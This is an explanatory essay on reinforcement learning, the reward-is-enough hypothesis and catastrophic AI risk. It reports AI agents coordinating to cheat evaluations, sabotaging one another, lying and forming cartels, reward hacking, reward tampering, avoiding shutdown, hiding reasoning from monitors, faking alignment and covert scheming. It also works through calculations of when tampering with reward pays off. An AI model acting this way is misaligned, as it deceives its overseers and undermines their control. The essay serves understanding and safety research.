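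The incident is also an imperfect test of control. OpenAI acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and Anderson notes that the company had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and the attack subsided. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

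Jack Clark of Anthropic calls the attack a wake-up call. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) writes that people have historically been very bad at this kind of cooperation and self-sacrifice, and worries that AIs are better at it and much faster. The speed is hard to dispute, since the group grew from a single message to a large, organized operation in under three days. Whether AIs coordinate better is less certain. The agents sometimes overwrote one another's work and impersonated one another by accident, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes. By 13 July they had not found the general method of cheating they wanted, and they had spent most of their effort trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

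Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they warn that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. Their account of the motives of the agents they studied is less reliable than their message counts.

### Agents that want different things

Giving the agents different goals might prevent such a conspiracy, but it can cause other trouble. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents working on the same software to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. Anthropic also trained versions of Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, and in a simulated business competition they lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out.

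*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, agents that want different things may fight, and agents may collude when people need them to compete or to check one another. The remedies work against each other, because training agents to help their peers makes collusion easier, while training them to stick firmly to their own goals makes conflict more likely. Sutton treats cooperation as good in itself, so he has no way to distinguish a research team from a price-fixing ring. To do so, he would need to account for the people outside the group and whether they have a say.

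Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group can develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson reports that hackers exploited this by dividing an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces for different Claude agents. Refusal training was of little use because no single piece gave an agent reason to refuse. Someone would need to monitor what many independent AIs did in combination, but an authority able to see everything they did would be the kind that Sutton fears. Several independent monitors, each with a partial view, would be less dangerous but would also miss more.

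### Minds that corrupt one another

Sutton himself worries about cooperation between AIs. He and Patel discussed AIs that send out copies of themselves to learn, and Patel imagined a central mind growing ever more powerful by absorbing what the copies brought back. Sutton thought it would be harder than that, because "you can lose your mind this way". The returning knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and could change or take over the mind that absorbed it. He expects this to become a major security problem.

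The danger is greatest when one AI copies another's learned weights into its own, because those weights then become part of how it thinks. Reading another AI's report is safer because the reader can doubt it. This is a reason for AIs to stay separate and trade results, as Sutton's decentralized picture suggests, and staying separate might also prevent a single AI from absorbing everything. But the same danger gives each AI reason to be wary of the others, which makes cooperation harder, and checking everything they share for hidden goals would slow its learning from them.

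The Hugging Face agents had a mild version of this problem. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents eventually published signing keys. A signature proves who sent a message, but it can't show whether the advice is good or whether the sender has been corrupted. The agents had no comparable defence against one another's ideas, and the plan to attack spread through the board within hours. Anderson cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent, and separate work on subtler influences that would be much harder to filter out.

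Sutton's concern about hidden goals resembles what alignment researchers worry about when people rely on AI. A government that let an AI draft its laws would also be taking in material it couldn't fully check. If a superintelligent mind should be careful about what it lets into its thinking, people have at least as much reason to be, and to want reliable ways of finding out what an AI is trying to do.

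### If people have nothing left to offer

Even AIs that never fought or colluded might leave people with little influence. Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, makes this argument with Raymond Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being able to withhold their cooperation. These losses also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer depend on people can spend money on changing laws and culture.

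Since all this could happen without any AI disobeying its owner, Kulveit and his colleagues think that aligning individual AIs is not enough. Their argument is a serious problem for Sutton because his kind of cooperation depends on each party having something the others want. Economists can reply that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side still gains by concentrating on what it does best. But the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. If an AI could do a person's job for less than the cost of the person's food, the gains from trade wouldn't keep that person alive.

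People could still live well on what they owned or on payments from the state, as retired people already do. But workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and AIs would have no such expectation.

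## If reward is enough for intelligence, what follows for safety?

Whether AIs would keep treating people well once people had nothing left to trade depends on what the AIs want. In reinforcement learning, designers try to determine what an AI wants by choosing its reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton gave reward an even larger role in their 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that make up intelligence.

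### Simple goals, many abilities

The paper's main examples are a squirrel and a kitchen robot, which also appear in McGill University's course slides, *Reward is Enough*. The squirrel only wants to be less hungry. To do that, it has to recognize good nuts, collect them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. The robot's reward measures how clean the kitchen is, perhaps as judged by a person who inspects it now and then. The robot has to tell dirty dishes from clean ones, handle them and remember where they are. It also needs enough language to predict a mess from what people say, and enough social skill to "encourage young children to make less mess".

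Silver and his co-authors think abilities exist because they help an agent gain reward. For example, an animal that can tell a crocodile from a log is less likely to be eaten. AI researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as recognizing objects or predicting the next word, and then struggled to fit the pieces together. Go programmers had worked separately on patterns of stones, local fights and endgames. AlphaGo's only goal was to win, and it became good at all of them.

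The argument is plausible, but a rich environment doesn't always demand much intelligence. Barnacles and squirrels both live in the natural world, yet barnacles survive with almost no intelligence. An agent may likewise settle into a simple routine that earns a decent reward and never discover that a cleverer one would earn more. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complained that "Reward is enough" kept asserting it without offering specific evidence.

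Sutton's own defence partly supports Roitblat. In AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*, he told Stephen José Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition", because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and uses reward to specify those goals. On that definition the hypothesis can hardly be false. It is still an open question whether any learning method can acquire that ability in a reasonable time, and Sutton didn't claim to have answered it, saying, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

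### Three things reward might be enough for

In the usual mathematical form, the agent looks for the policy π (its way of choosing actions) that has the highest value of

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

s₀ is the starting situation, a₀ is the action the agent takes in it, s₁ is the situation that follows, and so on. The reward function R assigns a number to each combination of situation and action. As before, γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

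Silver and his co-authors argue that maximizing reward might be enough to produce intelligent abilities. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he put forward in 2004, holds that choosing the right reward function might be enough to express any goal a person could have. Someone could accept both claims and still doubt that training an agent on that reward function would make it want what its designers want, and safety depends mainly on what the agent ends up wanting.

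If reward does produce abilities, that alone is a reason to worry. To show how simple a goal could be, Silver and his co-authors imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation that collects pebbles. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) noted that this closely resembles a famous thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine whose job is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, then an agent's intelligence is no evidence that it has good goals. Money, technology and willing helpers are also useful for almost any aim, which makes acquiring them an instrumental goal.

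Vamplew and colleagues were concerned that a paper calling for general AI didn't acknowledge safety or suggest a reward that would suit people. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has since made a similar complaint about Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper.

### Can one number express any goal?

People usually care about several things at once. A robot taxi, for example, might be able to crawl, race or drive normally. On ten-point scales for safety and speed, crawling scores 10 and 0, racing scores 0 and 10, and normal driving scores 4 and 4. If a designer adds the scores with weights w and 1 − w, crawling gets 10w, racing gets 10(1 − w) and normal driving gets 4. Crawling or racing always gets at least 5, so a taxi that maximizes the total will never drive normally, whatever the weights. Alternating between crawling and racing would average 5 on both scales, but passengers would still be unsafe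 on racing days.

Vamplew and colleagues therefore want agents to receive a separate reward for each objective. Such an agent could adapt quickly when people's priorities changed, and could explain which trade-off it had made. They add that animals don't seem to be driven by a single reward, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is less convincing, because a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is.

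Silver and his co-authors wrote that one number can represent risk aversion as well as weighted combinations of objectives. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that weighted sums are the only combinations of objectives a single reward can represent. The proof assumes that the reward must rank every policy as the designer would, and that it is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action.

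Risk aversion is also hard to express as a reward. A cautious designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate showed that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward expresses this caution in every environment. They found a similar problem with the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which could keep a robot from doing things nobody can undo. Someone who knows an environment completely can penalize the states from which the start can't be reached, but no Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

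Some even simpler tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. Suppose a designer wants a robot to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which is which. If both arrangements earn the most possible reward, sweeping and mopping must be equally good in each room, so sweeping both rooms earns just as much. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved the point with an example that has this structure. Singh and Precup worked on both that paper and *Reward is Enough*. The team also drew random tasks in tiny artificial environments, 200 at a time, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks were impossible to express.

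Abel and colleagues devised algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists, and the McGill slides cite their work as a sign that finding one can be "surprisingly easy". But the designer has to supply the complete rules of the environment and say which policies are acceptable. Most of the test environments had four situations and three actions, which allows only 81 fixed policies. A real kitchen has far too many policies for anyone to sort this way. The team also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who trains a robot in a test kitchen therefore can't be sure that the same reward will work in a home.

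Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's 2004 idea holds. Under their reading of it, a Markov reward can express someone's goals if and only if that person's preferences among possible futures meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if the verdict is a tie.
2. Transitivity: the preferences don't go round in a circle.
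3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the event.

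The designer with two rooms breaks the fifth condition, because the value of mopping the second room depends on what the robot did in the first. Letting the reward take the earlier work into account fixes this, and Bowling and colleagues point out that it also works for some risk-averse goals. The first four conditions guarantee some form of reward, but calculating it may require remembering the agent's whole history.

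Some goals that break the other conditions are less sensible than they sound. Refusing to accept any chance of a death, however small, for any amount of convenience breaks continuity. But a robot with that goal could hardly move, because nearly everything it did would carry some tiny risk. A very large penalty for deaths would be more useful. Bowling and colleagues show that a rule like "earn as much as possible while keeping average safety above a minimum" can break independence. A taxi following such a rule could speed on some days and make up for it by staying parked on others.

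Completeness and transitivity are harder to satisfy when a reward has to serve more than one person. Majority votes among three people can be circular, with option A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If people share very few values, they have no common ranking for a reward to express. Even one person with perfectly consistent preferences would have to know them and turn them into numbers.

### A cleaner kitchen and a worse home

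The kitchen robot shows how hard that is. Suppose its reward is a daily cleanliness score out of 100. It scores 90 if it cleans after the family cooks, because a little grease always remains, and 100 if it keeps the family out of the kitchen. Keeping them out earns more reward every day, so a robot that maximizes J will prefer it whatever the discount factor.

A clumsy robot might still behave well. Suppose an attempt to keep the family out succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the family switches the robot off for the day and the score falls to 40. The attempt averages 100p + 40(1 − p), which beats the 90 from cleaning only if p is above five sixths. A robot that succeeds 70 percent of the time would average 82 by trying, so it cleans. After more training it would succeed 95 percent of the time and average 97, so it shuts the family out. Its score rises and the family is worse off,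 though nobody has changed the reward, and tests done before the extra training would have found nothing wrong.

Silver and his co-authors had already listed the skills the robot would need, including predicting mess from conversation and encouraging children to make less of it. A robot with those skills would be close to being able to persuade parents to order takeaway so that the kitchen stays clean.

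The designers could add 20 points for every home-cooked meal, so that cleaning up after cooking earns 110. But the robot might then earn more, 98 + 20 = 118, by talking the family into having toast, which leaves only a few crumbs. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark about how hard it is to assign a value to "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork", and a home is full of such details. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy trace many faulty rewards to people confusing what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Families want a clean kitchen largely because they want to cook and eat in it.

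Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal to use people's satisfaction to correct the reward would help with a locked door, because the family would complain. It would help less if the robot convinced them that they didn't like cooking, and it would give the robot a reason to influence their complaints, which is a form of reward tampering.

Another approach is to give the system a target to reach instead of a reward to maximize. Sutton told Hanson that a system like a thermostat, which only tries to reduce an error to zero, is in a way the opposite of one that maximizes reward. A robot that needed a score of only 85 would have no reason to shut the family out, but it would have no reason to let them in either.

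### Does an agent want its reward?

These calculations assume that the robot pursues whatever its reward measures. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training doesn't generally produce such agents. Someone who enjoys a pizza becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby, and few of those thoughts are about the brain's reward circuits. In the same way, if a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in the bin, training strengthens whatever made the robot do it, such as spotting trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button delivers reward and still not aim to press it. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes but didn't produce people who care about that above all.

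Turner's argument weakens the fear that a reinforcement-learning agent will, by its nature, try to seize the reward button. He thinks anyone who predicts this should explain specifically how training would create the desire. His argument also weakens the hope that finding the perfect reward function would make designers safe. Even a flawless one might produce a robot that cares about shiny surfaces, because they went along with reward during training. Turner advises people to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and to ask what kind of thinking a reward builds in the agent.

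He later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly and don't need a model of the world. The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay.

In a follow-up on his TurnTrout site, Turner distinguishes wanting the reward signal itself from earning reward in a way nobody intended, as when a coding model writes the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. He accepts that models often do the second, but says his essay was not about that. He cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that models don't seek the signal itself. In that experiment, Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

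That experiment dates from 2024. The later attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question, because most of the agents that first set out to cheat had no real solution available.

Turner now thinks agents that pursue reward for its own sake are more likely than he believed in 2022. He had assumed that an agent would form its main habits before it had any idea of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

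The family suffers just as much whether the robot wants a high score or likes an empty kitchen. According to Turner, though, the robot's behaviour depends on what happens during training. Reward can't strengthen door-shutting if the robot never shuts the door, but if it does so once by accident and scores 100, it becomes a little more likely to do so again.

Turner's original argument fits Silver's planned superlearner better than a language model, since an agent with no pre-training would start with no idea of reward. But the agent Sutton wants would also plan with a model of the world. Such an agent would not need to have shut the door to work out that an empty kitchen stays clean. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through possible plans as it acts, and Sutton's agent would do a lot of that.

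## Does learning from experience strengthen the case for catastrophic risk?

Silver and Sutton devote about a page of their 2025 paper, just before the conclusion, to the dangers of agents that plan and act for themselves. They warn of job losses and misuse, and think the risk of misuse grows when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. People then have fewer chances to step in, so they need good reason to trust the agents. They add that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human data and human ways of thinking.

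That last loss could be serious. Many current language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. If an agent thought in a code of its own, its monitors would have only its actions to check.

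Silver and Sutton also claim some benefits for safety. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when a pandemic changes society or hardware breaks, which a fixed system can't do. Perhaps even more importantly, in their view, such an agent could notice when its behaviour was worrying or upsetting people, and change it. They expect the slowness of physical experiments to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

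The claimed benefits of learning from experience depend on what the agent is rewarded for. An agent that can learn to work around a broken sensor can also learn to work around a monitor or an off switch if these keep it from earning reward. Noticing people's distress doesn't guarantee kindness, since a con artist also watches people closely for signs of suspicion.

### Why Byrnes thinks user feedback won't work

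Silver and Sutton propose using the user's satisfaction to keep adjusting how measured signals combine into a reward. They argue that if an agent started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

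Steven Byrnes has worked for years on how to give safe goals to agents of roughly this kind, which learn by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will probably overtake language models. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their proposal would produce an AI like a callous sociopath, which cooperates only while doing so benefits it.

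If a user asks for help getting fit and the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could earn more reward by taking the tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. A more accurate measure of exercise would prevent that trick, but the agent could then earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise without end.

The user would complain, and Silver and Sutton want complaints to change the reward. On DeepMind's podcast, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would adapt once its paperclips began to distress people, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that if signs of happiness raise the reward, the agent gains by pressuring people into showing them, or by changing the people. If a plan would draw complaints, the agent also gains by hiding it until it is too late for complaints to matter.

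Letting feedback choose among many possible rewards doesn't reassure him. He argues that even a clever way of choosing doesn't help if all of the rewards would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

A small experiment from 2017 supports part of this. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by showing people short videos and asking which attempt looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. This involved no intent to deceive, because the training rewarded whatever looked like success to people. A user's satisfaction has the same weakness, because people can only be satisfied or dissatisfied with what they know about.

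Byrnes also thinks people have the wrong intuitions about how a reinforcement-learning agent will treat them. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but doesn't start wanting any. An agent could likewise learn everything about human kindness without wanting to be kind. Most people are kind partly because of innate social drives, and language models are kind largely because their initial training makes them write like people. Byrnes argues that an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement would have neither source of kindness, unless somebody wrote a reward function that supplied one.

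### Why trial and error might stop working

Reinforcement-learning researchers already have a way to fix bad rewards. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, and it learned to score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while crashing and catching fire, than by finishing the race. Designers who see this can stop the program, change the reward or the game, and train again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and agrees that it works well for now.

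He expects it to fail once agents become good enough at planning, though until then the research would bring better demonstrations and larger profits. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to switch it off or edit it can prepare for that, perhaps by behaving well while they watch and by copying itself to other computers. An agent might first try this clumsily and get caught, but Byrnes expects its developers to train away the visible symptom and think they have solved the problem.

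Some of this has begun to happen. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents in September 2026, some of which took place after the company had added safeguards in response to the attack on Hugging Face. But people caught these agents, and Byrnes's argument depends on a later stage at which agents hide well enough that nobody catches them. He gives a good reason to expect that stage but doesn't show how suddenly it would arrive.

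### The best replies to Byrnes

One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that a sympathizer of Silver's might say the paper's sketch is insufficient, but researchers will be able to improve it before any AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes answered that nobody will know whether the problem has a solution until someone finds one.

Another commenter thought that cheating would hold back dangerous AI. An agent that fakes its results isn't much use, so companies might have to solve the problem of faulty rewards before their agents could become powerful. Byrnes replied that a reward button would get around this. A company could tell its agent to earn a billion dollars, and a person would press the button only after the money had arrived and the auditors were satisfied. The company would get rich without knowing what the agent would do if it could seize the button. Byrnes compared the method to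 giving someone a few hits of an addictive drug and promising more in exchange for obedience.

But the button works only if people can tell success from failure. Byrnes thinks this rules out using it to make AIs do alignment research, because experts keep disagreeing about which arguments in that field are right. The commenter thought that in many fields checking an answer was much easier than finding one, and hoped that AIs could therefore do most of the safety research while people kept them under guard. If Byrnes is right, companies could get their agents to do almost any work except alignment research, which is what they would need most.

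A third reader argued that an agent would learn early on that bullying people brings bad feedback, because it would still be too weak to get away with it. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program that learns not to lose its queen will never discover a queen sacrifice. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a chess program can try millions of bad sacrifices without consequence, while an agent that tried to coerce its user and failed would probably alarm everyone. The agent would have to simulate its attempts using an accurate model of how people react, which Sutton's design would eventually give it.

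In the same discussion, Byrnes conceded to Silver and Sutton that continual learning makes some errors less dangerous. The value function that an agent uses to choose between plans can be wrong in new situations, but an agent that keeps learning finds out when a plan turns out badly and corrects its estimate. A model with frozen weights could go on making the same mistake.

Learning from experience doesn't help if an agent makes an irreversible mistake, such as releasing copies of itself or rewriting its own reward function, or if it avoids the situation that would correct it. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never tries an addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. Some drinkers take medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant, which amounts to changing their own reward to suit their present values. That is admirable in a person, but a designer who relied on reward to steer an agent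 would not want the agent to do the same.

### Why very different goals lead to the same behaviour

Even an agent with a harmless goal could be dangerous if it gathered power to achieve it. Ma reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton gave the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that nobody meant that, but Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control because control is "the way to get stuff done". Control would then be an instrumental goal, as money and technology can be.

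Some researchers have dismissed such fears as a projection of human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically by asking what the best policy looks like across all the rewards an agent might have. Alex Turner later wrote the essay arguing that reward is not the optimization target.

Suppose an agent must end up either switched off or in a garden, a library or a workshop, and only its final state earns reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these endings in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids the off switch, though none of the rewards had anything to do with survival. If there were 99 places to go besides being off, the best policy would avoid the off switch in 99 out of 100 assignments.

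Turner and colleagues also defined how much power a state s gives the agent:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many different goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If the agent could choose among nine states to remain in, the power would be 9/10.

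The team proved that in many environments where people can shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man without the usual scoring, for example, it is best to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the agent has found the best possible policy and can completely observe a world with a finite number of states. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. The authors expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, but real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up, drops the optimality assumption and extends the argument to any way of making decisions that depends on the expected utility of outcomes.

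A result about most reward functions also may not apply to the one a sensible designer would choose, because Turner and colleagues gave equal weight to every way of distributing the rewards, and designers don't pick at random. A designer could reward the agent for allowing people to switch it off, but the reward would have to match what the agent expected to earn otherwise, which changes as it learns. If the reward is too small, the agent will still resist, and if it's too large, the agent has a reason to provoke people into switching it off.

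Turner has since become critical of his paper, because his later essay implies that theorems about the best policy are a poor guide to trained agents. The paper is still a good answer to people who think only a creature with human instincts would want to survive. It doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say when an agent that gained power would take it from others.

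### Taking over the reward

An agent might also try to raise its reward by interfering with how the reward is produced instead of doing the task, which is called reward tampering. It could alter the program that calculates its reward, or influence the people whose feedback trains that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares reward tampering to a 1954 experiment in which scientists put an electrode into the pleasure centre of a rat's brain.

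Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why a very capable agent might interfere with how its reward is provided. In their example, a box measures how well things are going in the world and displays the result as a number. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent could conclude that its goal is a high number on the box or a high number in front of the camera. All its experience so far fits both ideas, because the two numbers have always been the same. It can find out which is right by holding a card with a higher number in front of the camera. The reward goes up, and the agent learns that its reward depends on the number the camera reads.

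Cohen and colleagues argue that nothing in the agent's experience could teach it otherwise, because people can only tell it what they want by sending more reward. They assume that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations and lacks a strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended. They also assume that it loses little by trying out the card, that it has enough ways to act that some route to controlling the reward exists, and that it is likely to beat people in a contest that can be won.

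Gaining control of the camera doesn't by itself hurt anyone else, but the agent could then make its reward slightly more secure by spending more energy on defending it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* (2022) reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving them unable to grow food. This is the most doubtful step, because a fight with humanity could also put the reward at risk. An agent with a 99.9999 percent chance of keeping its reward has little to gain from starting one. The conclusion is more reasonable if the agent is so strong that a fight would carry almost no risk.

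Turner's objection also applies here, since an agent may never come to care about the number. In his replies to readers, Byrnes agreed that reinforcement usually makes an agent want whatever tends to come just before the reward, such as a press of the reward button, rather than the electrical signal behind it. He didn't find this comforting, because an agent that wanted people to press the button would still have reason to take control of the button or the people.

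### When is tampering worth it?

The agent's patience makes a great difference. Suppose that honest work earns 0.9 a day. Tampering takes five days, during which the agent earns nothing, and then has a 0.98 chance of securing a reward of 1 a day for good. If it fails, the agent never earns anything again. With a daily discount factor γ, the two plans are worth:

Honest work: 0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9/(1 − γ)

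Tampering: 0.98 × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + …) = 0.98γ⁵/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 9 and tampering about 5.8, so the agent stays honest. At γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 90 and tampering about 93, so it tampers. The two plans are equally good when γ is about 0.983. The honest and dishonest agents differ only in γ and have the same task, reward and risk of getting caught.

Silver and Sutton want agents that work towards goals months or years away. For a reward a year from now to count even a third as much as one today, the daily discount factor γ has to be about 0.997. At that value the five lost days hardly matter, and tampering is worth about 322, compared with 300 for not tampering.

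Better security would help by lowering the chance that tampering succeeds. At γ = 0.99, the agent does better to work honestly if that chance is below about 95 percent. But delay matters less to a more patient agent, and in the limit the agent will tamper whenever the chance of success is above 90 percent, the ratio of 0.9 to 1. Giving nearly the full reward for honest work would raise that threshold, but would leave less room to reward excellent work more than adequate work.

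Threatening the agent makes tampering more attractive. Suppose it learns that people will stop its reward after 30 days unless it takes control first. At γ = 0.99, honest work is now worth only about 23, and tampering is better if its chance of success is more than about 25 percent.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Stuart Russell and the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue that if an advanced AI's objective is to maximize its reward, withholding that reward gives it a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop". They extend the argument to any AI that plans far into the future more effectively than people. They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. That seems plausible because, in the example above, an agent with a 20 percent chance of success would behave perfectly, and a safe test can't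 offer it a real chance of taking over.

Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Sutton would surely call this centralized control. The ban would also cover the agents he and Silver are trying to build, if those agents became capable enough.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne looked at less drastic remedies and had concerns about all of them. Myopia means giving the agent a short horizon, like the γ of 0.9 above. Imitation learning trains it to copy people. Quantilization has the agent pick at random from the better actions a person might ordinarily take, instead of looking for the best one. Risk aversion makes it avoid gambles, and inverse reinforcement learning has it work out people's goals from their behaviour.

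Silver and Sutton want agents that have long horizons and discover actions no person would have taken, so myopia and imitation fit badly with their account of learning from experience. Byrnes points to MONA, a safety technique from other DeepMind researchers that trains an agent to pursue only short-term reward and relies on human approval to judge whether each step makes sense in the long run. MONA's developers worried about agents with effective strategies that people don't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton look forward to such strategies. Byrnes thinks, with regret, that long-term goals are probably necessary for real general intelligence.

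### Experiments on language models

Nobody has built an agent that could carry out such a takeover. But companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and use tools, and researchers have studied its effects on the models.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could fail. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because they allowed cheating.

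The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of attempts. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to be better behaved than it was. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

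When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Apparently the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with being a bad person, so cheating led it to behave badly in other ways. Being told that cheating was acceptable seems to have weakened that association.

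The experiment shows that reinforcement learning with a faulty reward can cause broad misbehaviour in a realistic setting. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers gave the model information about cheating and chose environments where cheating was possible.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as lying about a task or secretly underperforming, in a wide range of tests. OpenAI's model o3 took such actions in 13 percent of cases, and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7 percent. After the researchers trained both models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 percent for o3 and 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

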